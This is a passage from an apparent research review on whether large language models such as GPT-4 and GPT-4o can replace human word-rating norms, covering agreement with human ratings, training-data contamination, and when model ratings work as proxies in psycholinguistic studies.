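It is unclear how much of the gap between concreteness and dominance is due to GPT-4. Trott had no figures for how well individual people agreed on the Glasgow scales, and people may differ more about whether a word makes them feel in control than about whether it is concrete. The method also matters. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (Kello, Bruna and Thao, 2025) averaged ratings over ten shuffled lists of a different set of words, and about half of its correlations for the more advanced models were above 0.9.

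Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's valence and arousal ratings with the Glasgow norms and two larger sets of human norms, one by Warriner and colleagues and one by Mohammad. Using three sets also shows how well the human norms agree with each other.

| Pearson correlation between | Valence | Arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warriner and Glasgow | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Warriner and Mohammad | 0.86 | 0.68 |
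| Glasgow and Mohammad | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and Warriner | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o and Glasgow | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o and Mohammad | 0.87 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's valence ratings agreed with each set of human norms about as well as those sets agreed with each other. For arousal, its correlation with human ratings was 0.56 or 0.81, depending on the norms. The lower figure is for the Glasgow norms, which other people's arousal ratings predicted hardly any better.

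Hagihara and Miyazawa found much lower agreement on arousal, with rank correlations below 0.45 for all four of their models. Martínez and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.73 using the same norms, Warriner's, and the same version of GPT-4o as one of the four. They had the model rate nearly 14,000 words, one per request, with examples for each end of the scale. Hagihara and Miyazawa put all 695 of their words into a single prompt in shuffled order, and repeated this ten times. Perhaps the long lists made the ratings worse, or perhaps their words, which are ones toddlers learn, cover a narrower range of arousal.

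Their study covered 21 scales and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight Llama models. All four had rank correlations above 0.82 on concreteness, imageability and physical interaction. Iconicity was among the weakest scales, as it was for Trott.

The models did worst on function words such as prepositions and conjunctions. People rated *in* and *more* as more concrete than *of* and *because*, but the models gave them all low ratings. Only 111 of the 695 words were function words, so the overall correlation for concreteness stayed high.

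Small distortions in model ratings can carry over into later analyses. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier, and the models' ratings reproduced this pattern. But according to Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*, ratings from some models made the link between certain word properties and age of learning look stronger than human ratings did.

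### Idioms and metaphors

Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's concreteness ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings for 486 common idioms, compared with 0.81 for all phrases. The correlation was lower partly because most of the idioms had low ratings, which narrowed the range. Of the ten idioms with the biggest disagreements, GPT-4o rated nine as less concrete than people did, including *hold water* and *sit on the fence*. It rated only the tenth, *fat cat*, as more concrete. One might expect the opposite pattern, with the model taking idioms too literally and rating them as too concrete.

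In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) studied 687 metaphors such as *Sarcasm is a knife*, 469 in Italian and the rest in English. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to rate how familiar the metaphors were, how easy they were to understand, and how easily they called up a mental image. Not every metaphor had human ratings for all three qualities.

| Scale and language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
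| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Familiarity, English | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Imageability, English | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Imageability, Italian | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o clearly agreed with human ratings more than the smaller models did in Italian, but not in English. The English figures for comprehensibility and imageability are based on only about 50 metaphors each, so small differences between them mean little.

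Random variation in the answers can't explain the low correlations. When the team repeated the ratings through the programming interface, GPT-4o's two sets of imageability ratings for English metaphors correlated at 0.97 with each other but still agreed only weakly with people's. In general, the models made larger errors on metaphors that people rated highly, and they rated conventional metaphors as less familiar than people did. Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that the models separate literal from figurative language more sharply than people, who treat a conventional metaphor almost like an ordinary phrase.

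Some of the differences involved the body and the senses. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings for Italian metaphors correlated with people's at 0.77 for metaphors about psychological traits, such as *Parents are shields*, and at 0.60 for those about physical traits, such as *Some singers are nightingales*.

### Colours, tones and tastes

A language model can be trained on text about music without any audio. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used this to estimate how much information about perception language contains. They described pairs of stimuli in text, with tones given as frequencies and colours as web colour codes, and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar the two were. They averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with people's similarity ratings.

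| Stimuli | Correlation | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also peaked at this distance. To check whether GPT-4 was just looking up the standard frequencies of musical notes, the team shifted each frequency slightly so that it matched no note. The correlation remained high, at 0.95.

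The figure for consonants is low partly because the human ratings are less reliable. When the raters were split into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95 for pitch but only 0.63 for consonants. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is on a par with people, but if 0.63 is the uncorrected correlation between the halves, it is lower than the noise ceiling. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the two halves' combined ratings have a reliability of about 0.77, which puts the ceiling at about 0.88.

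GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but colours were not where it improved most on the older models. It exceeded the average of those models by 0.15 on colours and by 0.16 on both pitch and taste. When the team showed GPT-4 the colours as images, its similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.77, lower than with the codes.

### From emotion to the senses and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, took a less favourable view of what models can learn about the senses from text. They asked how much of a concept such as *flower* someone could learn from language alone, without smelling or touching one. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,442 words four times each on scales from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. They used seven Glasgow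 scales, such as valence and concreteness, for what they called the non-sensorimotor domain. From the Lancaster norms they took six sensory scales and five motor scales, each motor scale covering a different part of the body.

On most of the non-sensorimotor scales, the averaged model ratings had correlations above 0.50 with the human averages. Agreement was significantly lower on the sensory and motor scales for all four models.

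Lower agreement could simply mean that people disagree more about those scales. Xu and colleagues therefore also correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, and each person's ratings with those of other people. They then counted the scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
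| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The counts fall from the first domain to the last, but every success on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4. So the other three models' failure on those scales can't be a general limit on language models.

Comparing one scale at a time can miss how the scales combine. *Pasta* and *roses* might both get high ratings for smell, but *pasta* is much more like *noodles* once taste and appearance are included. Xu and colleagues treated each word's ratings within a domain as a point in space, measured the distances between all the words, and correlated the model's distances with those from each person's ratings. Similarity was again highest in the non-sensorimotor domain. For the two GPT models, it was only slightly lower in the sensory domain but much lower in the motor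 domain. For the two Google models, it was already much lower in the sensory domain, and the motor domain did not differ significantly from the sensory one. The gradual decline in the study's headline result therefore combines two different patterns.

The pattern of correlations hardly changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for the words' concreteness, so differences in concreteness don't explain the results. They suggest that people write less about movement than about other aspects of a concept, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

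To examine the effect of images, the study compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The newer model in each pair had learned from images as well as text. The study also measured how closely each scale was related to vision in the human ratings. Imageability was closely related (0.69), while taste had almost no relation (0.01). The newer models' agreement with human ratings improved most on the scales closest to vision. A scale's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variance in how much agreement changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

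This fits the idea that images help, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and the companies have published little about their training. Some scales also left more room for improvement than others. GPT-3.5's ratings of valence, which has little to do with vision, already correlated with people's ratings at 0.90. The results of Marjieh and colleagues count against the idea, since GPT-4 improved as much on pitch and taste as on colours. A proper test would need two models that differed only in whether they had learned from images.

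### Sensory ratings in context

The Lancaster raters saw each word on its own, so someone rating *market* had to decide which kind of market to think of. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. At least ten people rated each sentence, on the same eleven scales as in the Lancaster norms. They rated *fish market* higher for smell and taste than *stock market*.

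Trott's new analysis used GPT-4 ratings from his earlier work, so it did not test a newer model. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.45 for actions with the head to 0.75 for touch. They were mostly higher for the senses than for the parts of the body, in line with the results of Xu and colleagues. But people also agreed with each other less about actions. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. When Trott pooled the scales in the same way, GPT-4's correlations were 0.84 and 0.64. GPT-4 was ahead of the average person by a similar margin in both cases, which suggests that its lower agreement on actions comes at least partly from noisier human ratings. Noisier ratings can't fully explain the other models' results, because those models still fell short when Xu and colleagues compared them with individual people.

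Pooling ratings across the senses itself raises the correlation with human norms. GPT-4's correlation is 0.84 for all the senses together, which is higher than for any single sense. People rate most words higher for sight than for smell or taste, so a model can raise the pooled correlation just by doing the same.

Trott and Bergen also checked which scales rise and fall together. GPT-4 reproduced the human pattern well, including the close link between smell and taste. Its correlations among the eleven scales correlated with the human ones at 0.88, whereas Trott had found only 0.65 for the nine Glasgow scales. Trott and Bergen regard GPT-4's results as a minimum, since newer models may well do better.

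### Differences between models

Most of these studies tested a few models from one or two companies. Kriegmair and Wulff collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open-weight models, covering more than 100,000 words and 14 norms. They wanted to know whether models differ in how they judge particular words, or only in general habits such as giving high numbers. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1, and the analysis split every rating into five parts:

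rating = overall mean + word + model + word-and-model combination + residual

Suppose the overall mean for concreteness is 3. Models generally rate *bicycle* 1 point above that, and one model rates everything 0.2 points higher than the others do. It also tends to rate *bicycle* a further 0.3 points higher, so its expected rating for the word is 4.5. If it answers 5 on one occasion, the residual is 0.5.

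On average, differences between words that the models shared accounted for 32.1% of the variance in the ratings. Differences specific to particular combinations of word and model accounted for 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender association. The models' general rating tendencies and residual variation made up the remaining half or so. Each model also deviated from the others in a consistent way across norms. Its deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on other scales than from another model's deviations.

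A model's general tendency to give high ratings adds the same amount to every word's rating, so it doesn't change the model's correlation with the norms. Averaging several answers reduces the residual variation. It doesn't remove a model's tendency to rate certain words unusually high or low, and those words will differ in another model.

Kriegmair and Wulff averaged each model's correlations with the 14 human norms, and these averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Averaging five answers at temperature 1 gave better agreement than a single answer at temperature 0, by 0.032 on average, and the advantage held for all ten models and all 14 norms. Temperature 0 makes a study easier to repeat, but agreement is slightly lower.

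They conclude that the models' judgments are partly distinct from human judgments, not just noisy copies of them. The consistent differences between models support this. The moderate correlations with human ratings are weaker evidence because the study did not compare them with noise ceilings, and some norms, such as arousal, vary considerably between groups of raters.

One of the 14 scales measures how strongly people relate a noun to morality or rules, using about 750 nouns. It doesn't measure whether people think an action is right or wrong, so agreement on it wouldn't show that a model shares their moral judgments.

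### The results side by side

The correlations below cannot be used to rank models or domains, because the studies used different items, prompts and types of correlation, and their noise ceilings differ or are unknown. A correlation of 0.57 for consonants may be closer to its ceiling than a higher correlation for another task is to its own. Le Mens and colleagues' correlation of 0.90 for mysteries would have been 0.69 if they had tested only mysteries. Most of the figures come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024.

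| Study | Models | Items and ratings | Correlation with human averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trott | GPT-4 | ambiguous words, nine Glasgow scales | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| Martínez and colleagues | GPT-4o | 62,889 phrases, concreteness | 0.81 |
| Hagihara and Miyazawa | two GPT and two Llama models | 695 early-learned words | above 0.82 for concreteness, below 0.45 for arousal |
| Marjieh and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | similarity of stimuli in six modalities | 0.42 to 0.92 |
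| Le Mens and colleagues | GPT-4 | typicality of books and tweets | 0.78 to 0.91 |
| Mangiaterra and colleagues | GPT-4o | metaphors in English and Italian | 0.37 to 0.79 |
| Xu and colleagues | two GPT and two Google models | about 4,442 words, 18 scales | above 0.50 on most non-sensorimotor scales, lower on the others |
| Trott and Bergen | GPT-4 | 448 sentences, eleven sensorimotor scales | 0.45 to 0.75 |
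| Kriegmair and Wulff | ten open-weight models | 14 norms | 0.48 to 0.67 (average for each model) |

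## Whether the model has memorised the norms

The Brysbaert, Glasgow and Lancaster norms were all online years before OpenAI released GPT-4. If OpenAI trained the model on these files, a high correlation between its ratings and the norms may show only that it memorised them. Researchers call this overlap between training and test data contamination. In their norming guide, Conde and colleagues point out that a model trained on published concreteness ratings for *table* and *freedom* may reproduce them well and still do badly on words whose ratings were not in its training data.

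### Four ways to get *atom* right

Brysbaert's raters gave *atom* a mean concreteness of 3.34. A model could answer 3 for at least four reasons, which lead to different expectations for words nobody has rated.

| Possibility | What lies behind the answer for *atom* | What to expect for a word without norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim recall | The model has stored 3.34 from the published table | Agreement collapses, because there is nothing to recall |
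| Blurred recall | Training on the table left a tendency to place *atom* near the middle | Agreement falls, though ratings of similar words may help |
| Knowledge of the scale | Articles about concreteness explain what makes a word concrete, and the model applies the explanation | Agreement holds if the model knows what the word means |
| Generalisation from use | Ordinary text about atoms shows that they are physical but that nobody can see or hold one | Agreement holds if the word is common enough in the training data |

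A model might have memorised the exact ratings of a few words that many articles quote as examples, and estimate the ratings of other words from how they are used. To rate a word without any memorised ratings, a model needs to have learned something about both the scale and the word's meaning.

A single correlation can rule out one extreme case, in which the model recalls every published mean and rounds it to a whole number. If the norms have a standard deviation of 1, such ratings would correlate with them at about 0.96. Most reported correlations are well below that, so those models can't have been recalling every mean. But a correlation of 0.8 fits any of the other three possibilities, or a mixture of all four.

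### Decimals, ambiguous scales and spread

Kello and colleagues tried to separate recall from generalisation in four closed models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. They chose 390 words with human ratings on the nine Glasgow scales, humorousness and socialness (how far a word's meaning involves other people). The models rated the words in lists of 78, and the researchers reshuffled the lists and repeated the task until they had ten ratings for each word on each scale. They asked for ratings on a continuous scale, such as 1.0 to 9.0, so that a model that had memorised the published means could reproduce them.

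The models answered almost entirely in whole and half numbers, and occasionally with other values to one decimal place. The published means all have more decimal places, so the answers weren't copies of them. This counts strongly against verbatim recall, at least with a prompt that asks for a rating and doesn't mention the published mean. It is much weaker evidence against blurred recall, because Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o still tended to answer in whole numbers after fine-tuning on 2,000 age-of-acquisition ratings with decimal places. A model could therefore have learned from the published means and still answer 3 or 3.5.

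Agreement with people was lowest for arousal, dominance and humorousness, whose definitions Kello and colleagues consider ambiguous. It also tended to be lower on scales where people's ratings varied more (r = −0.32). Recall could be worse on such scales, although Kello and colleagues see no reason why it should be. Published arousal norms disagree with each other far more than valence norms do, so a model that blended several published sets would match any one of them less well on arousal. The correlation of −0.32 is also weak evidence. It would not be statistically significant across 11 scales, so the reported test presumably counted each scale once for every model, even though the models' results are hardly independent.

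The spread of a model's ten answers also correlated weakly with the spread of human ratings (about 0 to 0.5). Kello and colleagues argue that a model couldn't use a recalled standard deviation to make its answers to separate requests vary by the right amount. That seems right, but the match has a simpler explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings with a mean of 6.9 can't spread as much as ratings with a mean of 4. Any process that gets the means roughly right, including blurred recall, will therefore match some of the spread. Kello and colleagues predicted human spread from model spread without adjusting for the mean.

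### Regrouping the word lists

When Kello and colleagues set the temperature to 0, the variation in answers fell by only 18 to 25% for the GPT models and 4% for Gemini, so most of the variation came from the other words in the list. They examined this effect more closely with the Lancaster norms, using 384 words for the senses and another 384 for actions.

In one condition, the models rated the lists that the Lancaster raters had seen. In the other, Kello and colleagues sorted the words by their human ratings for vision or for action with the mouth, and cut each sorted set into eight lists, so each new list contained words with similar ratings. They also added ten words with the highest vision or mouth ratings as reference points.

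Regrouping raised the models' average correlation with human ratings from 0.46 to 0.59 for the mouth and from 0.35 to 0.61 for vision. All four models improved on both. Kello and colleagues argue that the original lists should have cued recall better, and that neighbouring words instead helped the models calibrate their ratings. The result rules out a fixed lookup, in which the model returns one stored value for each word regardless of the other words.

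However, the researchers had sorted the words by the very ratings they wanted the models to predict, so the grouping contained information about the answers. Suppose a model's estimate for each word is off by a random amount. Across 48 words with similar human ratings, the errors largely cancel, so the average estimate is close to the human average for that list. If the model shifts each rating towards the average of its list, it will correct some of its errors. This works equally well whether the estimates come from partly memorised norms or from ordinary text. A fairer test would group the words by something other than their human ratings.

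Kello and colleagues also acknowledge that one could have argued for the opposite result, a fall in agreement, because the new lists differed from those in the original study. A fall would also have been consistent with generalisation.

### Estimates of naming times

Kello and colleagues also had the models estimate naming times, the times people take to start reading a word aloud. Psychologists have published naming times for decades, so we might expect a model that recalled published data to do at least as well on them as on ratings. The models did much worse, explaining 10 to 15% of the variance in the human times. A statistical model with four simple predictors (length, frequency, regularity of spelling and type of first sound) explained 34%, so noise in the human data alone doesn't account for the low figure.

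The models' errors are more informative than the low figure. In predicting people's naming times, length had a standardised weight of 0.23 and the first sound had a weight of 0.26. The first sound matters because some sounds take longer to become loud enough for the equipment to detect. In the models' estimates, length had a weight of 0.47 to 0.75 and the first sound had almost none. A model that copied the published times would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The models seem more likely to have applied a general idea that long words are harder to read.

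This is good evidence that the models generated the naming times without recalling them. Extending the conclusion to ratings means assuming that the training data made both kinds of number equally easy to learn, which outsiders can't check for a closed model. The data might contain many copies of one table and none of another. The same objection applies to Conde and colleagues' finding that models agree better with the Glasgow norms than with the Lancaster norms, although both are public.

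Prompting may also be a poor way to get response times from a model. *To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can estimate valence or concreteness from a prompt alone, but need fine-tuning to estimate how quickly people recognise words. A model that responds poorly to a prompt may therefore still have learned something from published times.

Kello and colleagues conclude that their results favour generalisation, but they allow that published data may have played some undiscovered role. For example, the model might recall those data imprecisely and adjust what it recalls to the surrounding words, which would be compatible with everything they found about ratings.

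### Memorised questionnaires

There is more direct evidence that models memorise psychological materials, though it concerns questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They tested the models' knowledge of the wording of the items, how researchers score them, and which answers produce a given score.

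In one test of wording, models received a questionnaire's name and an item number and had to write out the item. The average similarity to the real text was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 that Han and colleagues got by comparing the items with a short definition of the trait they measure. GPT-5 reached 0.56. In another test, models had to fill in a missing keyword, such as *reserved* in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". They succeeded on 39% of items on average, and GPT-5 on 79%.

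The models did best at matching items to traits, averaging 0.94 out of 1. Han and colleagues count this as evidence of contamination, since guessing among five traits would give only 0.2. But a person who had never seen the questionnaire could work out that being reserved has to do with extraversion. They could also work out which answer gives a high or low score, another task the models did well. The tests of wording are harder to pass without having seen the questionnaire, and they give strong evidence of contamination for GPT-5 but weak evidence for many of the other models.

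Even GPT-5's result doesn't show that it has memorised word norms. The personality questionnaire has 44 items, which are repeated word for word in many papers and on many websites. The Brysbaert file has nearly 40,000 means, and few people have had reason to quote most of them. Learning a questionnaire also doesn't give a model people's average answers. The equivalent for concreteness would be learning Brysbaert's instructions, which explain the scale but don't provide the ratings. Han and colleagues' results make it plausible that models have learned this kind of material.

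A comparable test for norms would ask a model for each word's published mean rating to two decimal places. Someone who knew each mean to within half a point would guess the exact figure about once in a hundred tries. A much higher success rate would be strong evidence of verbatim recall.

### New ratings for old words

Researchers can also wait until after a model's release to collect ratings for words that nobody had rated before, then compare the model's agreement with these ratings to its agreement with published ones. The words need to be new as well as the ratings, because new ratings of previously rated words tend to resemble the old ratings.

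For *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* (2025), Green, Kong and colleagues asked people at what age they could first read and write 11,074 words. They tested GPT-4o before releasing the answers, and its estimates correlated with the new ratings at 0.67 for reading and 0.70 for writing. Green and colleagues argue that testing before release rules out contamination. But they took all the words from norms that Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert published in 2012, which give the age at which people first understood each word. The new ages correlate with the old ones at 0.82 for reading and 0.84 for writing, so a model that reproduced the 2012 norms perfectly from memory could have matched the new ratings better than GPT-4o did.

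It is possible to check whether GPT-4o's estimates were just a noisy copy of the 2012 norms. If they were the old norms plus random error, the error would be unrelated to the new ratings, so that

r(model, new) = r(model, old) × r(old, new)

GPT-4o's estimates correlated with the old norms at no more than about 0.75, so the formula gives at most 0.62 for reading and 0.63 for writing. The actual correlations were somewhat higher. The comparison is rough because the correlations between old and new ratings come from a smaller set of words, but it suggests that GPT-4o drew on something besides the 2012 norms, possibly ordinary text or other published ratings.

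Two further results support this. When Green and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 2012 instructions, its average age estimate was close to the published one (7.63 against 7.70), but its errors on individual words typically ranged over more than six years. Its estimates were also slightly better than the 2012 norms at predicting how quickly people recognise words. They added 0.8 percentage points to the variance explained by word frequency and length, while the norms added 0.1. A copy of the norms with random errors could not predict recognition speed better than the norms themselves.

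GPT-4's iconicity ratings correlated at 0.63 with a large recent set of human ratings, whereas an older published set correlated with the recent one at no more than 0.55. GPT-4 therefore can't have relied only on the older set, and Trott considers contamination an unlikely explanation.

### New ratings for new words

Familiar English words that nobody has rated are hard to find. Siew, Chang and Wong (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor*, turned to colloquial Singapore English, which has many words that other English speakers don't use, such as *suay* (unlucky) and *sakar* (to flatter). They took 283 words and short phrases from a Wikipedia page and had 297 students rate them, each on a single scale. They then asked GPT-4o for the same ratings, once with a general prompt and once with one that identified the items as Singapore English. They calculated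 weighted means from the log-probabilities.

| Scale | Correlation, general prompt | Correlation, dialect named | Correlation between two halves of the raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valence | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concreteness | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Humour | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

For nearly all these items there were no human norms to recall, so a model can agree fairly well with people without having memorised their ratings. The evidence is slightly weaker for valence, because other researchers had already used software to estimate the sentiment of Singapore English words. Naming the dialect in the prompt roughly doubled the correlations, which is consistent with GPT-4o using what it had learned about the words' meanings. Some items, such as *sod* and *your head*, look like ordinary English, and the model may have rated the wrong meaning when the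 prompt didn't name the dialect.

The correlations for valence and concreteness are lower than those GPT-4o achieved for standard English. Partial recall of the older norms would produce this gap, but so would generalisation, because the Singapore words are presumably much rarer in the training data. Distinguishing the two would require new words that match the old ones in how often they appear in text, how widely their ratings vary and how reliable those ratings are.

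The test would also need about 1,000 old words and 1,000 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.80 to 0.75. Collecting the new ratings is feasible. Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can give about 1,000 ratings an hour, and that 10 to 15 people per word are usually enough. Finding 1,000 suitable new words may be harder.

New data also provide a check on memorisation outside word norms. Marjieh and colleagues collected their own similarity ratings for pitch and consonants, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised them. It could still have learned from textbooks that notes an octave apart sound alike.

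Equal agreement with human ratings on old and new words would show that a model doesn't depend on recalling ratings word by word, but the published norms could still have influenced it. As Green and colleagues recount, Sendín and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 Spanish age-of-acquisition ratings, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Conde and colleagues add that the improvement extended to words outside the 2,000. If published norms have a similar effect during pretraining, seeing Brysbaert's table could improve a model's rating of *suay*, which isn't in the table.

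### What would need the training data

Prompting can show that a closed model has memorised the norms if the model reproduces exact values it could hardly have guessed. Failure to reproduce them is weaker evidence that it hasn't memorised them, since a different prompt might have succeeded. Conde and colleagues similarly warn that methods for detecting whether a particular text was in the training data can miss contamination.

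For a single word with published norms, such as *atom*, imprecise recall and generalisation would both produce a rating near the human mean, so researchers can't tell from the rating which one produced it. They would need the training data to find out whether it included the norms, in how many copies, and whether some words were missing and could serve as a comparison. With a closed model, they have only the owner's stated cutoff date for the data, which they can't verify. Even if they found Brysbaert's table in the data, they would still need to know how a model trained without it would have rated *atom*.

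## When model ratings can stand in for human ratings

A proxy is a measure that researchers use in place of another for a stated purpose. Psychologists, for example, count how often a word occurs in film subtitles and use the count as a proxy for how often people have encountered the word. How good a proxy GPT-4o's concreteness ratings are depends on the study, because an error that is harmless in one study can determine the result of another.

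### Four purposes

| Purpose | Needed besides a high correlation | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting stimuli | Errors that are small compared with the difference between the word lists, and unrelated to it | People rate the chosen words |
| Filling gaps in a norm set | The same scale as the human ratings, and unrated words that resemble the rated ones | People rate a random sample of the missing words |
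| Estimating a population mean | No average error, or one of known size | People rate a random sample, and the researcher corrects the estimate |
| Testing a theory | The same relations to the other variables in the theory | Substitution analysis |

Suppose a psychologist needs 40 concrete and 40 abstract words for a memory experiment. If the lists differ by three points in concreteness, errors of half a point on individual words hardly matter. Errors can matter more when the lists must match. If the lists should be equally pleasant but the model rates abstract words as more pleasant than people do, the lists will look matched when they aren't. But people can easily check 80 words. At the rate of 1,000 ratings an hour that Conde and colleagues assume, each human rater would need about five minutes per scale.

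When model ratings fill gaps in a set of human norms, their values matter as well as their order. Green and colleagues found that GPT-4o's estimates of the age at which people could first read a word were on average 0.98 years higher than the human ones. If these estimates filled the gaps, a word's listed age would depend partly on whether people had rated it. The missing words are often rarer than the others, so the extra year could be mistaken for an effect of rarity. Subtracting a year from every model estimate would help only if the model's error is the same for rated and unrated words.

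Someone who wants the average concreteness of the words in a dictionary needs to know the model's average error, which a correlation doesn't measure.

Testing a theory is the most demanding of the four, partly because a model may base its ratings on the very variables the theory is about. Green and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's estimates of the age at which people learn a word may draw on features such as the word's frequency and structure. A psychologist who wants to know whether people recognise a word quickly because they learned it early, or only because it is common, needs an age measure that isn't partly based on frequency. GPT-4o's estimates predicted recognition speed slightly better than human ratings did, but this doesn't make them a better measure of when people learn words.

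### Replacing human norms in a regression

In a substitution analysis, a researcher runs the same regression twice, once with human norms and once with model ratings, and checks whether the conclusions change. Each coefficient in the regression estimates how much the outcome changes with one predictor while the other predictors stay the same. The conclusion reverses if a coefficient changes sign, but the consequences of a change only in size depend on what the theory predicts.

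Trott repeated a published analysis by Winter and colleagues, who had predicted people's iconicity ratings from other properties of the words, but used GPT-4's iconicity ratings as the outcome. None of the eight coefficients he compared changed sign, though the ones for word frequency, age of acquisition and sensory experience changed significantly in size.

A second analysis modeled human and GPT-4 ratings of how related two uses of an ambiguous word are. Again no coefficient changed sign, but four of the five changed in size, and all the effects were larger in the human ratings. For instance, whether the two uses had the same meaning affected the human ratings more than GPT-4's.

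To compare two coefficients b₁ and b₂, Trott divided their difference by its standard error:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A value beyond about ±2 counts as significant. The formula treats the two regressions as independent, although they use the same words. Since words that are unusual for people are often unusual for the model too, the test probably misses some real differences.

Trott also used GPT-4's ratings as a predictor. He calculated the distance between two uses of a word from their ratings on the eleven sensorimotor scales, then used this distance to predict people's relatedness ratings. The regression explained 71.8% of the variance with GPT-4's distances and 71.9% with human ones, although the two sets of distances correlated at only 0.58. The other predictors in the regression presumably explained most of the variance, so the overall fit was a poor test of whether the distances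 were interchangeable.

Trott concludes that GPT-4's norms can replace human norms in such regressions without changing the theoretical conclusions. That holds if the theory predicts only the direction of an effect, but even the direction can change in other analyses. In the Glasgow ratings, the correlation between valence and arousal changed from positive to negative when GPT-4's ratings replaced the human ones, and the correlation between semantic size and dominance rose from 0.09 to 0.38.

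Siew and colleagues ran a substitution analysis on their Singapore English words. They had 56 people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a real word in Singapore English. They then predicted the response times for 135 words from the four ratings, along with word length, frequency and two spelling measures. The coefficients below give the change in response time, in milliseconds, when a rating rises by one standard deviation, so a negative number means that higher ratings go with faster responses. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

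| Rating | Human norms | GPT-4o's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valence | −20.3* | −4.7 |
| Arousal | −27.7* | −10.6 |
| Concreteness | −24.4* | −22.8* |
| Humour | −13.9 | −32.5* |

A researcher with only GPT-4o's ratings would have reported that people recognise funny words faster and that pleasantness makes no detectable difference. The human norms support neither statement. With the model's ratings, humour also became the strongest of the four predictors, which is odd because GPT-4o's humour ratings agreed least with people's.

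However, a coefficient can become significant without changing much. By Trott's test, none of the four coefficients differs significantly between the two analyses, and the largest z is about 1.2. The study had too few words to show whether GPT-4o's ratings behave differently. The human norms' advantage was clearer for accuracy, where their AIC (a measure of fit, where lower is better) was 13 points lower, than for response times, where it was only about 3 points lower. Siew and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether model norms reproduce known effects on behaviour as well as whether they correlate with human norms.

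A substitution analysis that includes only well-established effects also can't show how often model ratings would produce a false one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which Cui and colleagues had language models stand in for the participants of 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. These were simulated experiments rather than word ratings, but the same concern applies to both.

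Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected model answers for exploratory work, such as deciding which hypothesis to test on people next. For confirmatory work they recommend combining the answers with human data, because close agreement between the two in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in another.

### Correcting a mean with a small human sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the average human rating when most words have only model ratings. People rate a small random sample of words, and the model rates both this sample and a much larger one. The researcher uses the small sample to measure the model's average error, then subtracts that error from the model's average for the large sample.

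Let yᵢ be the human rating of word *i* in the small sample of *n* words, and let *f* be the model's rating of a word. The large sample has *N* words. The estimate of the mean human rating is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(large sample) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

and its standard error is

SE = √(s²(f − y)/n + s²(f)/N)

where s(f − y) is the standard deviation of the differences between model and human ratings, and s(f) that of the model ratings.

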